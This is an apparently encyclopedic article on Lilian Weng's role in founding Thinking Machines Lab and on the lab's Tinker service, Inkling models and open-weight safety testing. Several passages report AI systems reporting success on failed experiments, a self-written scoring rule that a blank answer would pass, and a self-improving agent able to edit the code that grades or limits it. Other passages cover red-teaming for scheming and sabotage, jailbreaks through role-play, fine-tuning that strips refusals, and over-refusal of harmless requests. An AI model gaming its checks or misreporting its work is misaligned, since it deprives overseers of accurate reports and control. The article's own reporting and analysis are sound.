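# Lilian Weng and the founding of Thinking Machines Lab

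## Lilian Weng's part in founding Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it publicly on 18 February 2025 with five co-founders, including Lilian Weng, who had been running safety systems at OpenAI a few months earlier. The lab sells Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing AI models to their own purposes, and in July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling. Weng stepped down later that month and returned to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026).

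### From a robot hand to safety systems

Weng came to AI safety after working in several other fields. She is from Shaanxi, China, and studied information management at Peking University from 2005. Her doctorate at Indiana University Bloomington was on complex networks and how information spreads through social networks, according to a profile on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026). She then worked at Dropbox and the lending company Affirm.

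Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on its robotics team. She was a core contributor to the team's best-known project, Dactyl, a two-year effort in which a human-like robot hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The team trained the hand in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and is rewarded for those that work. They varied the simulated conditions widely at random so that the hand could handle a real cube without any real-world training data.

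In 2021, as OpenAI turned to language models, Weng began to lead its applied research team. 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the team's safety work as practical: test data for harmful content, classifiers to detect it, and methods to make a model produce less of it. This work was more a part of shipping products than of the theoretical effort to work out how to control a machine smarter than its makers.

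After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, she took on the Safety Systems team. 爱范儿 credits her with building it from nothing, while 虎嗅网 describes her job as consolidation. Both could be right if she combined work previously spread across OpenAI into a single team. The team had more than 80 people by the time she left.

OpenAI promoted Weng to vice president of research and safety in August 2024, and she resigned three months later. She said that after seven years she was ready to reset and explore something new, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026). She did not publicly criticize OpenAI's approach to safety, then or afterwards. There is no basis for treating her exit as a protest, though she may have had complaints that she kept to herself.

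### The launch

The other founders also came from OpenAI. Murati had been its chief technology officer and, for a few days in November 2023, its interim chief executive, after the board dismissed Sam Altman and before it reinstated him. John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI. Barret Zoph had been its vice president for post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists the remaining two, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, among the researchers who came from OpenAI.

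The day after the launch, Weights & Biases' *Thinking Machines Lab* put the team around them at 29. Some had come from Meta and the French company Mistral. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* (2026) gives a later figure of 42 "founding members", which presumably includes people who joined soon after. The lab introduced the team by what its members had built, including ChatGPT, Character.ai and PyTorch, the free software that much of the field uses to train its models.

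In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab named three gaps it meant to close. Scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lags behind what the systems can do. Knowledge of how to train these systems is concentrated in a few top laboratories, which, in the lab's view, limits both public debate and people's ability to use AI well. People also find it hard to adapt the systems to their own needs and values.

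A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. *Fine-tuning* changes those weights by training an existing model further on new data or rewards. A hospital that wants a model to write notes in the hospital's format, for example, can describe the format in its instructions every time, which leaves the weights unchanged, or it can fine-tune the model on several thousand good notes. Fine-tuning usually takes computing clusters and specialist engineers, and the lab later built Tinker to remove that difficulty.

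In the rest of the statement, the lab promised to address the problems it had described. It would publish papers and code often, and build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Its safety work would include helping outside researchers by sharing code, datasets and *model specs*, which are written descriptions of how a developer wants its model to behave.

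Weng's own start date is less clear than the launch date. On 28 July 2026, 爱范儿 wrote that she had founded the company with Murati exactly 20 months earlier, which would be late November 2024, within weeks of her resignation from OpenAI. The same article elsewhere dates the founding to February 2025. A staff directory page, The Org's *Lilian Weng*, lists her as co-founder from January 2025. The founders must have been at work for some time before the launch to recruit 29 people, and the sources probably count from different moments in that period. A start between late November 2024 and January 2025 is about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows.

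### What "co-founder" meant

Lightspeed, one of the lab's investors, published a list of the lab's leaders on its page *Thinking Machines*. The page lists Murati as co-founder and chief executive, Schulman as co-founder and chief scientist, and Zoph as co-founder and chief technology officer. It lists Weng, Tulloch and Metz only as co-founders.

Weng's title is on record, but her function at the lab is not. The safety passage in the launch statement has no named author, so calling her head of safety or crediting her with the lab's safety policy is, for now, a guess based on her years at OpenAI. She may well have written the passage. Its emphasis on preventing misuse and on testing in the real world would suit someone who had spent three years on classifiers and evaluations, but it would also suit most people who have released a chatbot to the public.

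Her farewell letter is better evidence because she describes the job firsthand in it, though only in outline. She wrote that she felt guilty about trying to rest while the company sprinted to release Inkling. She had considered a narrower role but decided against it. According to 爱范儿, she felt she was not doing the job properly unless she could give her full energy to her responsibilities. The Next Web quotes her as wanting something "more predictable" and "scoped" next. 虎嗅网 takes this to mean that she was giving up a founder's open-ended responsibility for the whole company, rather than AI research. That seems a fair reading, and it makes it less likely that she had spent her time there managing one well-defined safety department.

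In the letter, she also made some of her few public comments about the lab's output, calling Inkling a remarkable milestone in the company's history. She was on sick leave for at least part of the final push, so she was praising her colleagues' work at least as much as her own. On X she added, "The future worth building is human," a line that would have fit in the launch statement.

### "Why We Think"

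Weng gave a much fuller account of her technical thinking in two long essays on her blog, Lil'Log. They are personal essays, not lab policy. She has kept the blog since 2017, before she joined OpenAI, and describes it in *Welcome to Lil'Log* as her learning notes. The first essay's closest link to the lab is an acknowledgement thanking Schulman for feedback and "direct edits".

That essay, *Why We Think*, appeared on 1 May 2025. It is about test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use more test-time compute by writing out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Weng reviews the research on how to do this well and asks why it should help.

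She answers partly with an analogy from psychology. People have a fast, intuitive, error-prone mode of thought and a slow, deliberate, more reliable one, and a model that answers immediately has only the fast one.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. The same figure appears in a Chinese digest of the essay, Lil'Log's *为什么我们要思考*. A model with 10 billion weights performs about 20 billion operations for a one-token answer, whether the question is "what is 2 + 2?" or a competition problem. If it first writes 500 tokens of working, it performs about 10 trillion. A chain of thought therefore lets the same model put more computation into harder questions.

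Weng also puts the matter in terms of probability. Call the question *x*, the answer *y* and the reasoning in between *z*. The reasoning is a latent variable, something that affects the outcome without being part of it, and the chance of a given answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead there:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over every possible z

The first factor is how likely the model is to reason in a certain way, and the second is how likely that reasoning is to end in the answer. Written like this, better reasoning becomes a search problem. Developers can train the model to make good lines of reasoning more probable, or they can have it try several and keep the best. (The formula is also a warning. Bad reasoning that happens to arrive at the right answer counts towards the sum just as good reasoning does.)

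### "Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement"

The second essay, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026), came out on 4 July 2026, about three weeks before she left. It is about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to design, train and evaluate better AI systems. That topic is close to the job she then took at OpenAI. Weng traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could design machines better than itself.

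Weng expects the early gains in AI self-improvement to come from the *harness*, her term for the system around a model that runs its tools, manages its memory and checks its results. She thinks self-improvement is unlikely to start with a model rewriting its own weights, as people commonly imagine. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex owe much of their success to their harnesses. A good harness puts the model in a loop of planning, acting, testing and trying again. It keeps logs and notes in files, because a long project produces far more text than a model can process at once. It can also start several copies of the model on parallel tasks and collect what they find.

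All of this is software, and models now write software well. Weng's central argument in the essay is therefore that the harness itself is becoming what AI improves. Researchers first optimised the wording of prompts, then the material given to the model, the order of its work, the harness code, and finally the code that does the optimising.

One of her examples, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues (2023), shows how the recursion works. An "improver" is a program that takes a solution to some task and calls on a language model to return a better one. The researchers score an improver by the average quality of what it produces over many tasks. Then they hand the improver its own code as the next thing to improve:

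Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁; M)

Here Iₜ₋₁ is the current improver, û is its average score, M is the language model, which stays the same throughout, and Iₜ is the new improver. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that a recursive structure is not enough, and that the model must also be capable enough to improve the mechanism.

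In the later Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own harness, and only versions that score well enough stay in the pool to produce successors. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. Weng is less enthusiastic about SIA, a system that attempts to improve the harness and weights together. She calls the evidence for it "provisional" because its experiments compared the method with weak baselines.

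Evolving a harness works when a computer can score the result quickly and reliably, as with faster chip code or a programming contest. Weng doubts that it carries over easily to research, where the value of an idea may take years to show. She cites an experiment by Trehan and Chopra (2026), who gave language models basic tools and asked them to go from an idea to a finished paper. Human experts picked four ideas to run in full, and one became a paper. The models swapped the proposed method for a simpler one when the programming got hard, and reported success based on failed or noisy experiments.

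Her years in safety show most clearly in her writing on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. She published a long essay on it in November 2024, the month she left OpenAI. A self-improving loop makes the problem worse because it optimizes for whatever signal it gets. An agent that must pass certain tests may learn those tests and little else, and one that can edit its own harness might change the part that grades it or the part that limits what it may do. Weng proposes keeping both parts outside the loop and adding tests the system has never seen, audits of its working, and human review "at decision points that matter".

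She does not specify which points those are, and she grants that nobody yet knows how much of the oversight can itself be automated. She holds that humans should "move up the stack", supervising at a higher level instead of dropping out. This only loosely fits the lab's talk of AI that works with people, because the launch statement described collaboration as a kind of product to build, while in the essay the machine does most of the research and people step in at chosen moments.

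## Open science and human-AI collaboration in the lab's products

At launch, Thinking Machines Lab promised frequent "technical blog posts, papers, and code", but not the weights of its models, so its commitment was narrower than the phrase "open science" suggests. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, though its training data and code may stay private. The launch statement mentioned such models only in a list of things the team had built before. The lab later went beyond its promise by releasing open weights, but those releases don't show whether it published research as promised.

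The lab promises to build systems that work with people instead of focusing "solely" on full autonomy. Because of the word "solely", a company could sell autonomous agents and still keep that promise, as long as it also built something else. Where the lab has put its effort is more informative than the promise.

### Tinker

The lab announced Tinker, its first product, on 1 October 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, reported that the private beta was free and that charges would begin within weeks. Tinker is an API, a service that a customer's program calls over the internet. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, the customer controls the training method, and the service manages the many chips that do the computing.

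A customer first chooses a model and prepares examples or a way of scoring answers, then writes the training loop. This is a program that repeats a few commands, and the research firm Sacra lists four. The *forward_backward* command runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates how each trainable weight should change for the model to do better on them, and *optim_step* makes the change. The *sample* command gets the model to produce text, which the customer can check or score. The *save_state* command stores the trained model, which the customer can then download and run elsewhere.

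Tinker fine-tunes with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here W is the original matrix, γ is a constant, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA is as large as W, but B and A together have only 262,144 entries, 1.6% as many. The number 32 is the *rank*. A higher rank lets the add-on learn more but takes more compute to train. Because W never changes, one server can hold a single copy of a huge model alongside many customers' add-ons.

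Tinker charges by the token, with separate rates for reading text, generating it and training on it. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the November prices for one of the lab's newest models: $1.50 per million training tokens, or $3.00 with the longer context setting, and $1.00 per million generated tokens. At the lower rate, training on 10 million tokens costs $15. LLM Reference lists generated text from the smaller Inkling 2 Mini at $0.50 per million tokens. Tinker also offers other developers' open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, calculated that Tinker is cheap for occasional experiments and for large models, but two to four times as expensive as renting chips for small models. (Huynh was writing for Beam, a cloud company with computing of its own to sell.)

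The best-documented customer is Mantic, a forecasting company. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, describes how Mantic's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained it on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, rewarding it for giving a higher probability to what actually happened. They tested it on a set of tournament questions, using a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models they tested. This is a customer's own account on the seller's website, but it includes enough detail for others to try the same thing.

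### The research posts

Two days before Tinker's launch, the lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of LoRA, the fine-tuning method Tinker uses. Earlier research had left it unclear when LoRA could match full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. John Schulman and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They used one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset, and ran separate reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics problems. For every condition they tried a range of learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, because a badly chosen rate could make either method look worse than it is.

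LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than LoRA's added weights could store, and it sometimes performed worse with large batches of examples. It worked much better when the researchers applied it to all of the model's layers. Many earlier users had applied it only to the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other. The attention-only approach did worse even with about the same number of trainable weights.

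In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. The researchers attribute this to how little information the reward provides. An answer to a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens, but the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, which is roughly one bit. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training provided about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 add-on for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights, far more than it needs to store that much information.

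LoRA also saves computation. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA at rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. With the matrix and rank in the example above, LoRA takes 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

The study's reinforcement learning experiments covered only mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and the researchers could not adequately explain why. The lab also had an interest in the result because it was about to sell LoRA training. But it published the method in detail, and Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, gives instructions for reproducing the results in its guide *LoRA Without Regret*.

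Thinking Machines Lab's earlier post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, has less to do with selling Tinker. It looks at why a language model can give different answers to the same question even with its deliberate randomness turned off, and traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

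The lab's researchers traced variation in a model's answers to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the chip may add numbers in a different order when the size of the group changes, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed chips whose parts finish their work in an unpredictable order. The researchers showed that this wasn't the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time.

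The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order stays the same whatever the group size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and identical outputs after it, with an overhead of about 34%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the lab released code with the post. The lab later used the same technique in its own training and reported an overhead below 5%.

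Both posts are the sort of work the lab had promised, though whether it has published often enough is more debatable. Its research blog, *Connectionism*, carried four posts between 10 September and 27 October 2025, the first of them almost seven months after the lab's launch. In 2026 the lab put a good deal of technical detail into product announcements instead. These can contain real research, but a company has a product to sell when it decides what to include in them.

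### Interaction models

In May 2026, the lab made its most direct attempt to keep the collaboration promise by previewing its interaction models, which are designed to handle live speech, video and text, including interruptions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* argues that ordinary chat interfaces push people out of the work because a chatbot waits until the user has finished, then takes in nothing new while it replies. Users can rarely specify everything they want in advance, so they need to be able to correct the system as it works.

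The lab's interaction model repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and produces 200 milliseconds of output. It can therefore talk while listening, or speak up because of something it sees. Most voice systems rely on a separate component to guess when the user has finished speaking. If asked to count push-ups, such a system may agree and then stay silent because nobody speaks again. For harder problems, the interaction model passes the conversation to a second model, which reasons and uses tools in the background while the first keeps talking to the user.

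In the lab's tests, the model responded after 0.40 seconds on average, against 0.57 for the fastest competitor. It scored 77.8 on a test of handling interruptions and background speech, where the next best system scored 54.3. On a test of intelligence that used spoken instructions, it scored 43.4%, which beat the other fast models but trailed the 48.5% scored by OpenAI's voice model in its slower reasoning mode. The lab wrote or adapted several of the tests because few existing ones measured what it was trying to build. Long sessions and poor internet connections remained a problem, and the lab's larger models were too slow to use this way.

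None of these tests measures whether a person and the model do better work together than either would alone. The lab quotes another developer's admission that some users found a leading model too slow to work with interactively, and that it performed better when left to run by itself. The lab takes this as a reason to build better interfaces, but it could equally mean that people will prefer to delegate some tasks.

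### The Inkling models

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026, having trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many specialized parts that uses only a few of them for each token. It has 975 billion weights but uses 41 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Three more models followed by late November:

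| Model | Date in 2026 | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion |

When it launched, the lab said it was building models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields like science and programming. Inkling did not reach that standard, and the lab acknowledged this, calling the model "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, Inkling scored 77.6%, against 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, it scored 29.7%, behind Claude at 53.3% and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 at 40.1%.

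The lab offered Inkling as a good base for customization instead. It handles images and sound, and users can set how much it thinks before answering. On one coding test it needed a third as many tokens as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the same score. In a demonstration, Inkling fine-tuned itself through Tinker to avoid the letter "e", which took about 27 minutes. (The scoring rule it wrote gave full marks to any answer without an "e", so a blank page would have passed.)

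The second generation is much stronger. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points on its overall index, against 13 for Inkling-Small, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The Decoder had reported 40 points for Inkling-Small in the summer, so Artificial Analysis appears to have changed its scale since then. The company said the new model would rank first among open-weight models from outside China once its weights were released. The lab initially offered the model only through Tinker and planned to release the weights a week later.

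Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small is a competitive open model but is still behind the best closed ones. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it came second to a DeepSeek model on two coding tests, scoring 72.1% against 77.0% on one of them. On 69 problems in speeding up chip code, it solved about 54 within ten hours, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

The same announcement emphasizes "long-horizon autonomous work". The lab trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and its demonstrations include a city simulator and a working PC emulator. This doesn't break the lab's launch promise, which ruled out only an exclusive focus on autonomy. But the lab now competes on much the same measures as the companies it criticized for putting autonomy first.

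Inkling 2 Mini fits the promise of open science better. It runs on a laptop and passes each token through its middle layers three times, which adds computation without adding weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) came with open weights and a second model that lets researchers vary the number of passes and study the effect.

The lab has been less open about its data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, welcomed the first model's permissive licence but found "almost nothing of interest" in its training data documentation. People can download and modify Inkling, but they can't learn much about the 45 trillion tokens it was trained on. This is a significant gap for a company that had complained about a few laboratories keeping training knowledge to themselves.

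### Was Inkling "trained from scratch"?

The lab said it had trained Inkling "from scratch". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The lab also said Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely followed DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model.

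The claim is true in the usual technical sense, because training from scratch means starting with random weights instead of someone else's trained ones, even if the model uses a published design. The lab also made changes to the design. Raschka, an AI researcher who writes about model architectures, points to several less common features, including a different way of keeping track of word order.

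The lab used the Kimi data after the main training. According to weijinresearch, in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, the lab started post-training with other models' outputs. This took little computing power, and most of the post-training effort went into reinforcement learning. A small amount of data at that stage can still affect how a model reasons and writes, so "from scratch" doesn't necessarily mean that Inkling learned nothing from its competitors.

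### The argument from dispersed knowledge

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, sets out the theory behind these products. Weng used its title as her parting line on X. A chef changing a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display uses knowledge that is *tacit*, meaning hard to put into words, and *local*, meaning specific to that kitchen or shop and changing with each day's results. The lab draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among everyone in an economy. The lab argues that more intelligence wouldn't have helped the planners and won't help an AI trained in one place. It concludes that people should shape AI where they do the work, including by training its weights.

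The description of kitchens and shops is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much other work resembles them. The lab grants that chess and mathematics are exceptions, because people can state the goal exactly and there is no hidden knowledge. Much of programming looks similar, since programmers can often express the goal as a test and the code is there to read. For Inkling 2 Small, the lab found tests alone insufficient and added an AI grader to judge how the model approached many of the problems. That suggests good programmers know things that tests don't measure, and that a central lab can train some of that knowledge into a model.

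Hayek's point about planners doesn't fully apply to AI either. Planners worked from statistics that arrived late and left out most of the detail, whereas an AI model can read a company's files and talk to its staff all day. Interaction models, if they work as intended, would gather the kind of knowledge that the lab considers hard to collect, and a central provider could learn from millions of conversations. Contracts and privacy rules might prevent this, but Hayek described a different obstacle. His argument is stronger for knowledge that goes out of date quickly.

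Even if knowledge has to stay local, users don't necessarily have to train the weights, because they can put what they know in the model's instructions each time. The lab replies that instructions change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. Mantic's results support fine-tuning, but Mantic trained on questions about public events. An investment task that the lab used to demonstrate Inkling 2 Small relied on public earnings calls. Both are evidence that specialized training helps, but they don't show that tacit, local knowledge made the difference.

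This arrangement is only partly decentralized, because a customer who trains a small add-on with LoRA depends on a model that already learned nearly everything else in one place. The lab profits from selling that combination, and acknowledges in the essay that its business does better when customers build on what makes them different.

The essay's example from industry is Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its automated lines so that people would keep learning how to improve the machines. It is a good example of people and automation helping each other, though it is only one company's decision and predates the current generation of AI. The lab expects agents to keep getting better at long tasks on their own, but objects that measurements of this leave out what people and AI can achieve together. It says a lab can't measure that by itself, so its central claim about collaboration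 remains largely untested.

The lab's own demonstrations make the question more pressing. In one, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Qwen model without help. 凤凰网 reports that Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The lab reported about 15% less prediction error on new data. Fine-tuning was supposed to be how people put their knowledge into AI. Even if an agent can do it, people still have to choose the goal and supply whatever the agent can't find out for itself. That could remain a large job in a kitchen, but may take little work wherever people can write the goal down in advance.

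## The lab's safety commitments and how it tested its models

Thinking Machines Lab made three safety promises at launch. It would prevent misuse of its released models "while maximizing users' freedom". It would share with the rest of the industry best practices and recipes for building safe AI. It would also share code, datasets and model specs to speed up outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values people intend.

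The first promise is the hardest to keep because its two halves conflict. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Once it releases the weights, it can do neither, and other people can train the model to stop refusing requests. In its launch statement, the lab praised post-deployment monitoring as a safety method, but it cannot monitor copies of Inkling on other people's machines. It therefore had to rely mostly on testing before release.

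### How the lab tested Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines published on 31 July 2026, described three kinds of test, starting with the lab's own evaluations. One set covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested both Inkling's knowledge and its ability to apply it. Another covered ordinary harmful requests, including some where the model worked as an agent with tools. The last paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The lab reported results in line with other open-weight models on all of them.

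The lab published figures only for how well the models refuse. The table combines scores from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). FORTRESS has one score for resisting harmful requests, which are often disguised, and another for helping with harmless requests that resemble them. StrongREJECT also tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Higher scores are better on every measure.

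| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

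The models score nearly the same on StrongREJECT but differ more on FORTRESS. On FORTRESS's harmful requests, Inkling had the best score of any open-weight model in its own model card, though MiniMax M2.7, which the lab added to the comparison two weeks later, beat it by a clear margin. Claude Fable 5 was much harder to misuse but did badly on the harmless requests, showing the sort of caution the lab had promised to avoid. GPT 5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both halves, so helpfulness alone doesn't explain Inkling's remaining weakness. The lab acknowledged that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play, and advised developers to add their own filters.

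Four outside organizations also had early access to Inkling for *red-teaming*, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the lab's model spec. Handshake AI tested child safety and how Inkling treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell a test from real use.

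According to the lab, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where they looked at safeguards, they didn't find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. The lab covers all four organizations in one sentence and gives no scores, so readers can't tell how hard each one tested the model or how close the results were.

The third kind of test matters most for an open-weight model. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be capable of it, and the lab accepts that refusals cannot serve as "a durable safeguard" once the weights are public. Its researchers therefore fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and ran the weapons and hacking tests on those versions. They found no new ability to help with such tasks, and the altered models remained comparable to other open-weight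 ones.

This is the right experiment to run, but the lab trained these versions only to be willing to do the dangerous task, not to be better at it, and a well-funded attacker might attempt both. The lab later asked outside researchers for ways to estimate how far a model's safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data and effort, which suggests that it doesn't regard the worst case as settled.

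The model cards also have no scores for weapons or hacking, with or without refusals. The lab's only statement on loss of control was that both models were "materially below frontier capabilities". Willison (2026) found Inkling's card much shorter than is usual for US labs. Outsiders can check the refusal figures, which matter less once the weights are public, but they have to rely on the lab's statements for the rest.

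### The argument for releasing the weights

The lab argued from these results that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Models as strong or stronger in the dangerous fields are already free to download, so Inkling doesn't extend what attackers can do, and defenders already have to cope with models at this level. Removing Inkling's refusals also didn't reveal substantially greater abilities.

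The lab also considered whether Inkling, because it handles images and sound and is easy to customize, might make an existing harmful ability easier to use. It concluded that Inkling didn't meaningfully broaden access, again because comparable models are available. That doesn't quite answer the question, since a model can be more convenient than its rivals without being more capable.

The argument is fairly strong as a case for one release by one company. Withholding Inkling would have done little good if an attacker could already download a better model.

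It works much less well as a rule for the whole industry, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the last, the best open model will be about twice as capable after 15 releases, even if every developer judged the risk added by its own release to be immaterial.

The real steps can be much bigger than 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the lab's November model scored 46% on a test of automating work, compared with 5% for Inkling-Small. On research-level physics, it scored 56%, compared with 34%. Stronger open-weight models from China were already available, so the lab's argument may well have held again, but general rankings don't measure knowledge of weapons or skill at hacking.

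Release is also permanent, while the tests describe a model on one date. Weng's essay on harnesses gives a reason to worry about this, because a better harness can make a model more capable with its weights untouched. Inkling could improve in the same way after its release. (So could the models the lab compared it with, so this does more damage to the claim that Inkling is safe than to the claim that it adds little.)

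The lab calls testing "an imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model can do in the real world. It also accepts that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier, and that its safety approach will have to change as well. The claim that comparable models are already available would be false for a model ahead of every other open one.

One possible solution is to build strong models that lack the dangerous knowledge. The lab hypothesizes that much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from particular documents. If so, developers could filter out those documents before training with little effect on the model's other knowledge. The lab cites early experiments by other groups in which filtering lowered scores on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. It acknowledges that a model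 with good general reasoning might work out what the filter removed.

Filtering looks less promising for hacking, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The lab also wants its models to program well, so it can't filter out programming. It has asked researchers whether fine-tuning could improve defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, more than offensive ones.

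### Staged release

For stronger models, the lab proposes to widen access in stages. A model might start with a limited group who can only send it requests, then open to the public under monitoring, and later become downloadable. Hosted fine-tuning through Tinker falls between request-only access and download. Customers can modify the model, but its weights stay on the lab's computers, where the lab can monitor use and cut customers off. The lab accepts that this allows more misuse than request-only access, though less than open weights.

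The stages are meant to give defenders time. Those with early access can patch their systems first, as selected organizations did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Others could fine-tune the model into tools that find flaws or block harmful requests, and safety researchers could study its internals. The sequence needn't end in open weights. The lab says it will choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

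Inkling didn't go through these stages, because the lab released its weights on launch day. Axios reported at the time that the lab was holding back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The lab released those weights on 30 July and published its release policy the next day, so it explained both decisions only after making them.

Inkling 2 Small was the first real test of the July policy. Citing the policy, Thinking Machines Lab opened the model to Tinker customers on 5 November with closed weights. People could talk to the model and fine-tune it, but they couldn't download their fine-tuned versions until the lab released the weights. The lab planned to do that the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming.

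This followed the policy in outline, but the stages were very short. Customers could fine-tune the model before the outside testers had finished, and a week gives defenders little time to patch anything. The lab also announced the week of the release before the results were in, which suggests it didn't expect them to change its mind. It had earlier let users of the coding tool OpenCode try unfinished versions under the name Fledge-Alpha, but that tested how well the model programmed. It is unclear whether the weights came out on schedule.

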